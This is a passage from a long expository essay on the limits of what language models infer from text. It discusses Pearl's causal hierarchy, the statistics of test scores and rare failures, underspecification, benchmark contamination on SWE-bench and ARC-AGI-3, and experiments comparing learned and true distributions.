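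Training can also lose information that the text contains. Kelly, in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that this happens to the link between a claim and the evidence for it. Training compresses text, and compression preserves what recurs. The form of a citation recurs in millions of documents, so a model learns how to write "Smith (2019) shows that". But the link between a particular sentence and a particular experiment occurs only once, and Kelly thinks compression does not preserve it in a form anyone could retrace. In his view, larger models will be more accurate and produce more convincing citations, but their answers still won't result from following the evidence.

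Kelly bases this on how training works and reports no experiments. His argument seems less convincing for well-known sources. If thousands of documents describe a famous paper's findings, the association between the paper and those findings recurs, and a model can learn it. He could reply that a learned association still doesn't let the model trace its answer back to the evidence. That may be right, but this reply concerns how an answer is justified, and he accepts that such answers are often accurate.

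### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Even a complete record of what happened may not be sufficient for the question of what would happen if people acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy with three layers:

- Seeing: how many of the patients who took a drug survived?
- Doing: how many would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone?
- Imagining: would a particular patient who died without the drug have lived with it?

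*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an imaginary example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with this visible symptom. The paper's probabilities give the following expected numbers for 2,000 patients.

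| Patients | Survivors among the treated | Survivors among the untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant (500) | 430 of 430 | 49 of 70 |
| Not resistant (1,500) | 0 of 150 | 405 of 1,350 |
| **All (2,000)** | **430 of 580 (74%)** | **454 of 1,420 (32%)** |

If doctors gave everyone the drug, only the 500 resistant patients would survive, or 25 per cent. If they treated nobody, 800 patients would survive, or 40 per cent, made up of 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others. But if the records show only treatment and survival, a reader sees just the bottom row, which makes the drug look excellent.

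In another possible world, there is no hidden resistance, doctors treat 29 per cent of patients, chosen by lottery, and the drug raises the chance of survival from 32 to 74 per cent. The two recorded variables, treatment and survival, have exactly the same joint distribution as in the first world. But treating everyone instead of nobody lowers survival by 15 percentage points in the first world and raises it by 42 points in the second. Recording the same two variables for any number of additional patients would not help anyone decide which world they were in.

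Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*, which states that for almost all causal models, data from one layer do not determine all the answers at the layers above, no matter how much data or computing power is available. "Almost all" means that a model chosen at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

The theorem also separates doing from imagining what would have happened otherwise, because no experiment can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Of the 966 untreated patients who died in the first world, the drug would have saved only the 21 who were resistant, or about 2 per cent. Calculating this share requires knowing the mechanism.

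The records don't determine the survival rate under universal treatment, but they do rule out some values. In the first world's records, 430 treated patients survived and 150 died, and the same would presumably happen to them if everyone received the drug. It is unknown how many of the 1,420 untreated patients would survive with the drug. Survival under universal treatment must therefore lie between 430 and 1,850 out of 2,000, a wide range of 21.5 to 92.5 per cent.

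Narrowing it further requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe in *Causal Inference*. Suppose the records also show who had the symptom, and we assume that doctors in the first world took the symptom into account but otherwise chose whom to treat at random. We can then fairly compare patients with the same symptom status. All the treated patients with the symptom survived, as did about 1.6 per cent of the treated patients without it. Since 475 patients have the symptom and 1,525 don't, treating everyone would leave 475 + 25 = 500 survivors, which is the correct figure. The records supply the frequencies in this calculation but not the assumption about the doctors. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of rules for working out, from a diagram of assumed causes, which effects one can calculate from the available data.

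Plečko and colleagues point out that causal assumptions without accurate frequencies are not enough either. A language model that had learned the right causal diagram but the wrong survival rates could still answer incorrectly, which is partly why they test what models know about population statistics.

### Causal knowledge in text

A model trained on text can learn something about the effects of actions. Unlike a table of treatments and outcomes, a corpus contains reports of randomised trials, in which researchers decided who received a drug, as well as textbooks that explain mechanisms and manuals that describe what happens when someone presses a button. A sentence reporting that a drug reduced survival from 40 to 25 per cent in a trial gives information about the effect of an intervention, even though the training algorithm processes it as one more string to predict.

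The theorem shows that causal conclusions require causal information, and text contains a good deal of it. The theorem's limit still applies where nobody has run the relevant experiment or described the mechanism. Text can also contain contradictory causal claims, and the claim repeated most often may not have the best evidence.

### Whether perfect prediction would be omniscience

Some people expected that next-token prediction alone, with enough data and computing power, would lead to superhuman knowledge. A model has to add in order to complete "5 + 4 =" reliably, so it seemed that a perfect predictor would have to know everything, and that one could ask it to complete "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is".

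A perfect predictor of text would reproduce what people write, whether or not it is true. Given a prompt that begins to state the cure for a disease that has none yet, it would continue as present-day writers do, with a comment about the state of research or a false claim. Even if it had somehow worked out a cure, stating it would make its predictions worse. Rewording the prompt to look like a medical textbook from 2050 does not solve the problem, because people who write such text today are inventing it, and a perfect predictor would imitate the invention.

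The argument is convincing about pure prediction, but it applies less directly to current products. In post-training, developers can reward correct answers instead of typical ones, at least where they can check them, and so bring out knowledge that a model trained only to predict text might not state. But if the corpus fits many explanations of a disease equally well, post-training can't bring out which one is correct, and someone has to do an experiment to find out.

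Others in the debate argue that good prediction forces a model to represent the causes of text, because those causes leave statistical traces. Corielli's alternating source is a small example. If the ideal predictor gives the alternating state a probability of π, it predicts alternation with probability (1 + π)/2. Its predictions therefore contain an estimate of the source's state, which never appears in the text.

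*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a more general result for text that arises from hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values. Under certain conditions, the internal representations that a model learns from next-token prediction approximately correspond to the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, even if different combinations of concepts can produce the same text. One condition, roughly, is that the concepts' probabilities change only slowly with respect to some tokens. The paper describes its conditions as mild, but they describe an idealised source, and it is unclear how closely web text resembles it.

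The two arguments are compatible. The theorem gives a model only the probabilities of hidden causes, and these may remain spread over many possibilities however good the model is. Learning to predict text pushes a model to represent causes to the extent that they affect the text. In the drug example, representing one world rather than the other would not improve predictions of the records, since both worlds produce the same records. If the corpus also included the report of a trial, doing so would improve prediction.

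### Information that arrives after training

Premise 5 is about training data, but a model can receive more information while people are using it. A search can return the election result, and the nurse can paste the blood test into the prompt. Feedback from users and from the programs a model runs also gives it new observations.

The new information has to be reliable enough to outweigh what the earlier text suggested. Corielli adds to his example a signal that names the hidden state correctly with probability γ. Suppose again that the source is tossing coins but the predictor gives the alternating state a probability of 0.9. The signal now correctly indicates coin tosses, and the predictor updates by Bayes' theorem:

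| Reliability of the signal (γ) | Revised probability of the alternating state | Predicted probability that the next symbol alternates (truth: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (pure noise) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The predictor comes to favour the correct state only if γ is greater than the 0.9 it started with, and only a perfect signal removes the gap completely. Corielli adds that the model must have learned to treat the signal as evidence. A retrieved passage may contain the right answer and still be useless to a model that has not learned how such passages relate to the text that follows.

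Kelly regards retrieval as a separate mechanism added to the language model, because it finds actual documents instead of reconstructing typical ones. On either account, premise 5 counts much less against a model that can look things up than against one that answers from its parameters alone. Somebody still has to notice that information is missing, and the user in the flood-plain example from Citizens and Technology Lab may not.

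## What test scores show about untested cases

Developers usually defend trusting a model's answers to new questions by citing its results on test examples kept out of training. The critics reply that good results do not show that the model has inferred the right account of the unobserved cases (premise 4). How far they are right depends on where the test examples came from and how rare failures must be for users to tolerate them.

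### The average error

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test questions wrong. If the questions are i.i.d. draws from some source, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, its error rate on further questions from that source is probably close to 10 per cent. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about one percentage point, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 12 per cent.

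This calculation requires no assumption about how the model works. The PAC learning guarantee needed the true rule to be among the learner's candidates, but the interval above would be the same for a neural network, a lookup table or random guessing with the same test score. A developer can therefore measure how well a model generalises on average without being able to explain why it does.

A test score applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. Suppose 90 per cent of the test questions are easy, and a model gets 1 per cent of the easy questions and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Its average error rate is 2.9 per cent. If half of users' questions are hard, the same model's error rate will be 10.5 per cent. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. A developer who knows the new proportions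 can correct the average, but only for the kinds of question that the test contained.

### Failures too rare to find

A model that passes every test may still fail in other cases. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, since ln 20 ≈ 3.0. After n tests without a failure, statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

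| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in a million would then take 4.7 million tests instead of three million. The bound is much weaker for small groups of cases. If one question in 200 concerns a rare disease, a test of 1,000 questions will contain about five of them, and if all five answers are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that disease is still 45 per cent.

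A service that handles ten million queries a day answers three million in about seven hours, so running enough queries is easy. But someone must also check whether each answer is right, which would take 50,000 hours at one minute per answer.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

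t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it has run so far. On this basis, expecting it to last another billion hours would require first watching it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Someone who starts with a favourable opinion of the program needs less testing, but their conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only a thousand, must already believe this before the test begins.

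Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In data from a command and control system, total testing time rose about twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the average time between failures rose only by a factor of about 3.6, from 289 to 1,054. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so test results from before the repair are weaker evidence about the program after it. Developers of language models face the same uncertainty when they replace a model, often within months, because they don't know how much the old model's results show about the new one.

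In engineering fields other than software, one test can cover many untested cases. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually doesn't allow this kind of inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

Their conclusion concerns what people can know before a system goes into use. Very reliable software exists, and they cite American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They also accept that much lower reliability can be enough. For example, a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone to justify a model whose rare mistakes would be catastrophic, but it has little force for a model that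 drafts letters.

### Equal scores from different models

Models with the same test score can behave differently on cases the test leaves out. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues showed this in *Position* (2024) with a very simple artificial language. Each string, such as aabb, is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every string therefore obeys two rules. It has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b.

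The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the source. A model can still obey the first rule by adding "bb", or it can add something else. Its choice has no effect on the test loss, which averages only over strings that do occur. (Solomonoff's bound leaves predictions after impossible histories open for the same reason.)

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language and gave it prompts that broke the second rule. Across 20 training runs, it completed an average of 43.7 per cent of these prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models, adding a signal that encouraged the equal-numbers rule in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

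Both sides can use this result. The loss did not reward the model for obeying the rule on impossible prompts, so when the model did obey it there, its inductive bias must have been responsible, as the critics would expect. But ordinary training produced that bias, and it extended the rule sensibly in over 40% of cases.

Real prompts are usually improbable rather than impossible, and Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for improbable prompts. It concerns *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting where an ideal predictor has this ability, they construct a second predictor that lacks it for a sufficiently long prompt, even though its average loss is arbitrarily close to the ideal. The two predictors differ only after a few long prompts, which are so rare that mistakes on them barely affect the average. They prove that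 such a predictor exists, but not that training would ever produce it, and actual language models do learn from examples in their prompts.

An earlier study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), measured how much models differ after ordinary training. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if the procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times and changed only the random seed, which controls the random choices in training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, that shared their initial training and differed only in the random choices of a final stage. They then gave all the models *stress tests*, which use images that differ from the training images in some specific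 way. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The lower averages show the effect of distribution shift, and the larger standard deviations show underspecification. Models that scored almost the same on the standard test differed much more on pixelated images. A model's standard score also did not predict its score on the altered images, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 51 per cent of the pictures of objects in unusual settings and 25 per cent of standard pictures of the same kinds of object.

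D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth type. The results for the first four gave no reason to prefer one version to the other.

They also tested BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to each of several tasks. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all the models were 96.0 to 96.5 per cent accurate, but they varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

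Underspecification differs from a conflict between the test and the intended use. In an example of such a conflict, which D'Amour and colleagues take from earlier research, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the data, so ignoring it would have lowered the model's score. When a procedure is merely underspecified, some model with the desired behaviour scores as well as any other. Developers can then select for that behaviour with little or no loss of accuracy, if they know what to test for.

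These models are old and small by current standards, and larger models may vary more or less. The table shows no consistent trend with scale, since the BiT models varied less than the ResNet-50 models on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. At any scale, a model's average score on one set of cases does not mathematically determine its behaviour on other cases.

### Tests that models have already seen

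The calculations so far assume that the test questions played no part in building the model. Developers can violate this assumption without training the model on any of them. Suppose they train 100 models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, and choose whichever scores highest on the same 1,000 questions. If the models' errors are unrelated, the winner will typically score about 83 per cent, with the extra three points due to luck.

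A more direct problem is *contamination*, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, requires models to repair 500 real faults in 12 open-source projects. The original repairs are public, and many developers train models on code from those projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini gave details of both the repair and the description when it had only the task's identification number.

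GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a parameter with a particular name, which the task description did not clearly request. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Such tasks were nearly impossible because the test had faults. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), mostly checks that would reject correct repairs. Those 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole set. If none of them could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 84 per cent. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent, so further gains might have reflected better memory of the test more than better programming.

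OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added, and the questioning shows only that models had seen some of the tasks. Still, the case for abandoning the benchmark seems strong, and Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but reported in a later post that scores on the new test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that it had begun looking for faults there too. Better models, exposure to the tasks or both could explain the rise, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

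Keeping test questions secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The official scores come from private puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on millions of the results. The foundation, which runs the tests, believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' standard number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

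After a model trains on puzzles similar to the private ones, its score is still a valid statistical estimate of its accuracy on more puzzles of that kind, because the private puzzles themselves were unseen. But the score no longer measures how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem, which is what the designers wanted to know.

### Tasks designed to be unfamiliar

The foundation tried to restore that measurement with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games that it released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and gives no instructions. Players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, then apply what they learned to harder levels. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

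To make the games new, the designers avoided resemblances to existing video games. They also treated two of their own games as too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter.

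A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1 per cent of the credit for a level. At release, the best score was 0.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives separate results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games:

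- With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Its best score was 62.7 per cent.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, the system also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed for it. Its best score was 99.9 per cent.

The harness affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, but never below 96.7 per cent on the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Comparing the two models on the same harness gives 62.7 per cent against 7.8. In July,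 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of Sol's low score to a harness that discarded its reasoning.

A score therefore measures a whole system, and changing the software around a model (its harness) can change its results as much as changing the model. The effect may be limited to some tasks. Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other public games that the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. This 2026 result is an example of a problem that D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020, that success on familiar cases may be weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

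Astra's results are nevertheless good evidence that a model can generalise well beyond its training examples. The scores come from 55 semi-private games. The foundation has to send these games to the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks, but memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the scores. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

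It is less clear how new the games were to Astra. OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games, deliberately or not, and outsiders have little way of checking. The games also involve objects, symmetry and gravity, which people have written about extensively. As in Goodman's puzzle, a case can be new in some respects and familiar in others. Astra's success shows that its inductive bias suits games that human designers find natural.

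Even if a model completed all 55 games perfectly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate for similar games would be about 5 per cent, because the sample is so small. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

The games also let a model test its guesses. If it misunderstands a rule, it can see the result of its next action and try something else. It gets no such feedback when answering a question about an obscure person's birthday, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not make that answer more credible. The results support trusting a model to generalise mainly when it can gather evidence as it goes.

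### From tests to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide-ranging review of research on AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how systems behave in practice. One reason is that the same model may underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, which makes comprehensive testing in advance very difficult. The report lists *field-testing*, which measures a system's performance in its real setting, as a complement to tests of the model alone.

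A hospital, for example, could estimate the model's average error for its own patients by having specialists judge the answers to 1,000 of its recent queries, chosen at random. This estimate would be much more relevant to the hospital than a score on a public benchmark. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. But the estimate would apply only to that model, surrounding software and mixture of patients. If the hospital bought a new scanner or the supplier updated the model, the specialists would have to judge a fresh sample.

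## Experiments that compare the learned distribution with the true one

Held-out tests reveal little about what a model has inferred about its source as a whole. To measure that, researchers need a source they already know as a whole. Some have invented a small language and chosen its probabilities. Others have used official surveys, the streets of Manhattan or the law of gravity.

### Number names

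Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, made a language whose probabilities they could set. It consists of the names of the whole numbers from "zero" to "two million", a total of 2,000,001 strings built from 32 words. In each main experiment they gave every number a probability, drew about 200,000 numbers at random (10 per cent of the language) and trained a transformer on them from scratch. The model had 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

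The model learned the grammar well. Fewer than 1 per cent of the strings it generated were malformed, such as "three hundred one thousand and forty", which lacks an "and" after "hundred". Further training did not remove the remaining errors, and training on a larger share of the language for the same number of steps made little difference.

The table shows how far the model's probabilities diverged from the true ones, as estimated from 10,000 test numbers. A perfect match would score zero.

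| How probability varied from number to number | Divergence at the first checkpoint | Divergence at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all numbers | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| Rising steadily with the size of the number | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| A wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| A wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The model did well on the first three patterns, although most of the language was missing from its sample. (It also fitted the peak of a bell curve centred on one million. The divergence there was still about 25 at the end, which Ranga and colleagues put down to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero.)

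The model failed to learn the wave that repeats every 3 numbers. In that distribution, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 is about 14 times as probable as one that leaves a remainder of 2, but the model gave all numbers roughly equal probabilities. The wave that repeats every 10 numbers is easier because a number's last word usually shows where it falls in the wave. For example, the last words of "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" both show that the final digit is 2. No single word shows whether a number is divisible by 3, so a learner has to combine all the digits, for instance by adding them.

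The sample contained ample evidence of the pattern. Sorting the 200,000 numbers by remainder would have shown that about 62 per cent had a remainder of 1 and 4.5 per cent had a remainder of 2. The model missed the pattern because of its inductive bias. The rule is very short in English or in a programming language, so a rule that is simple for people may not be simple for a network. The experiment does not show that a larger model would also fail.

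Ranga and colleagues found another, subtler error. A model trained on equally probable numbers gave too much probability to short names that often occur inside longer ones, above all to "one". About 1.1 million of the names begin with "one", and only one of them ends there, so after "one" the model should give stopping a probability of less than one in a million. If it gives one in 100,000 instead, "one" becomes eleven times too probable, yet the average loss hardly changes, which may be why the error is hard to avoid. Ranga and colleagues suspect that models of natural language have a similar bias, for example towards "yes" if it is the more common answer to questions in the training text. This is plausible, but experiments on number names can't establish it.

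### Population statistics

Plečko and colleagues compared models trained by others with ten large datasets about the population of the United States, covering subjects such as employment, health, drug use, household finances and arrests. Because the true distribution is known for the population but not for the text the models learned from, the results bear on whether the models describe the world accurately, and only indirectly on whether they match the source of their text.

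A typical question was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", followed by lettered answers. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. If "yes" had 0.01 and "no" had 0.03, they recorded 25 per cent for "yes". They averaged the results over different orders of the answers, because models may favour a particular letter. The question mentioned one characteristic, such as age, in 75 tasks and two to five characteristics in 94 harder ones.

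The score for each task is approximately

100 × (1 − model's distance from the truth ÷ baseline's distance from the truth)

with a minimum of zero. The distance is the total difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the groups in the population. The baseline makes the better of two uninformed guesses. One gives every answer the same probability, and the other, used only for yes-or-no questions, is always certain of the more common answer. A model scores 100 if its distance from the truth is within the survey's sampling error.

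Suppose that 10 per cent of a group have diabetes. A guess of 50 per cent is wrong by 40 points, but a guess of 0 per cent is wrong by only 10, so an error of 10 points is scored as zero. A model that estimates 15 per cent then scores 50, and one that estimates 20 per cent scores zero. This makes the scoring strict for rare outcomes, and a model with a rough idea of the right figure can still score near zero.

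The main results cover Mistral 7B, Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 7B and Phi-4, which are all open models of an earlier generation and mostly small. The best average score was 28 out of 100 on the easier tasks and 17 on the harder ones. The models did better on some subjects for which government websites publish the exact tables, such as the sex of graduates by type of degree. Plečko and colleagues suggest that the models saw those tables in training. Scores did not fall clearly as the number of characteristics rose from two to five, so the results are not good evidence for the curse of dimensionality.

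The form of the question explains part of the shortfall. Someone who knows that 10 per cent of a group have diabetes, and is asked whether a member of that group has it, should answer "no". A model that does the same with near certainty scores zero, even if it has learned the figure accurately. In an appendix, Plečko and colleagues asked the models for the probability directly, offering a choice of bands five percentage points wide. Phi-4's score rose from 17 to 33, Gemma 3's from 13 to 33 and the larger Llama 3's from 7 to 27, but the smaller Llama 3's score fell.

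Even these scores are low. A baseline that gives every group the national average for each task would score 46. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, tested on 63 of the harder tasks, did better than the open models but also failed to beat this baseline. A model could correctly show diabetes becoming more common with age and still score below the baseline if its figures were all several points too high. Such a model could not serve as a source of population statistics, though Sam Altman's remark about approximating distributions might lead people to expect that it could.

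In the one small test of whether looking things up helps, GPT-4.1 was given web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero again. The experiments do not show whether the text lacked the information or training failed to extract it. They also provide little evidence about current models, which are considerably more capable.

### A street map learned from routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point and a destination, then listed the moves between them as compass directions. The routes all followed a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, which the transformers never saw. The researchers tested whether the transformers had recovered a *world model*, meaning the states and rules behind the data.

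The first of three training sets contained the shortest routes between pairs of points, the second contained routes that would be the shortest if some streets were a little longer or shorter, and the third contained random walks. All the models seemed excellent. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of points were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest.

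Nearly all of the models' next moves were also legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that this is weak evidence of a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full, hardly any positions have a full column. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, can therefore pick any column legally in more than 99 per cent of positions.

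They therefore devised two stricter tests. In the first, the model should allow exactly the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. In the second, it should allow different continuations after routes that have reached different places. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones and having it continue from there.

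| Training routes | Routes to the same place treated alike | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid routes with detours at 1% of moves | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They then added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated errors did not explain the distortions in the model's map.

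General-purpose language models showed similar gaps on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating plans, it accepted the same further statements after both in only 21 per cent of cases.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since disputed the conclusion about the map in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They studied the internal activity of the random-walk model instead of drawing a map from its output. They averaged this activity over many visits to each intersection, then used the averages to identify the taxi's location from new activity. This worked at least nine times in ten for 99.6 per cent of the intersections. When they altered the activity to match a neighbouring intersection, the model chose the move that would have been right from that neighbour in 93 per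 cent of 200 trials. It did so in none without the alteration, and in 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection. The model was therefore using these representations, which identifying the taxi's location from them would not have shown on its own.

They argue that the model has a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The model has to represent thousands of intersections in a limited number of dimensions, so the representations overlap and can interfere. This happened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the map-drawing test, where destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training.

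Beckmann and colleagues also criticise the test that compares two routes to the same place. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model's activity still showed the correct intersection after almost every route. The low scores therefore reflected the difficulty of the remaining journey more than errors in tracking the taxi's location. Strengthening the representation of the taxi's true position after every move raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the two-route test from 0.52 to 0.69.

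This is a good answer for the random-walk model, though that intervention relied on the researchers knowing the true position. It does not work for the other two models. The same method could reliably locate only 13 per cent of the intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. Both models almost always failed when Beckmann and colleagues forced detours. They could plan excellent routes without a usable map of the whole city.

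### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Kepler's account predicts where a planet will be about as well as Newton's, but it doesn't predict how an apple falls. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer with 109 million parameters had the same limitation. They trained it on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

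Their test starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner must favour some ways of extending the data over others. The way a trained model extends a small amount of new data can therefore show what it favours. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the number to predict depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset. A model that used Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for physically similar situations. This one often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

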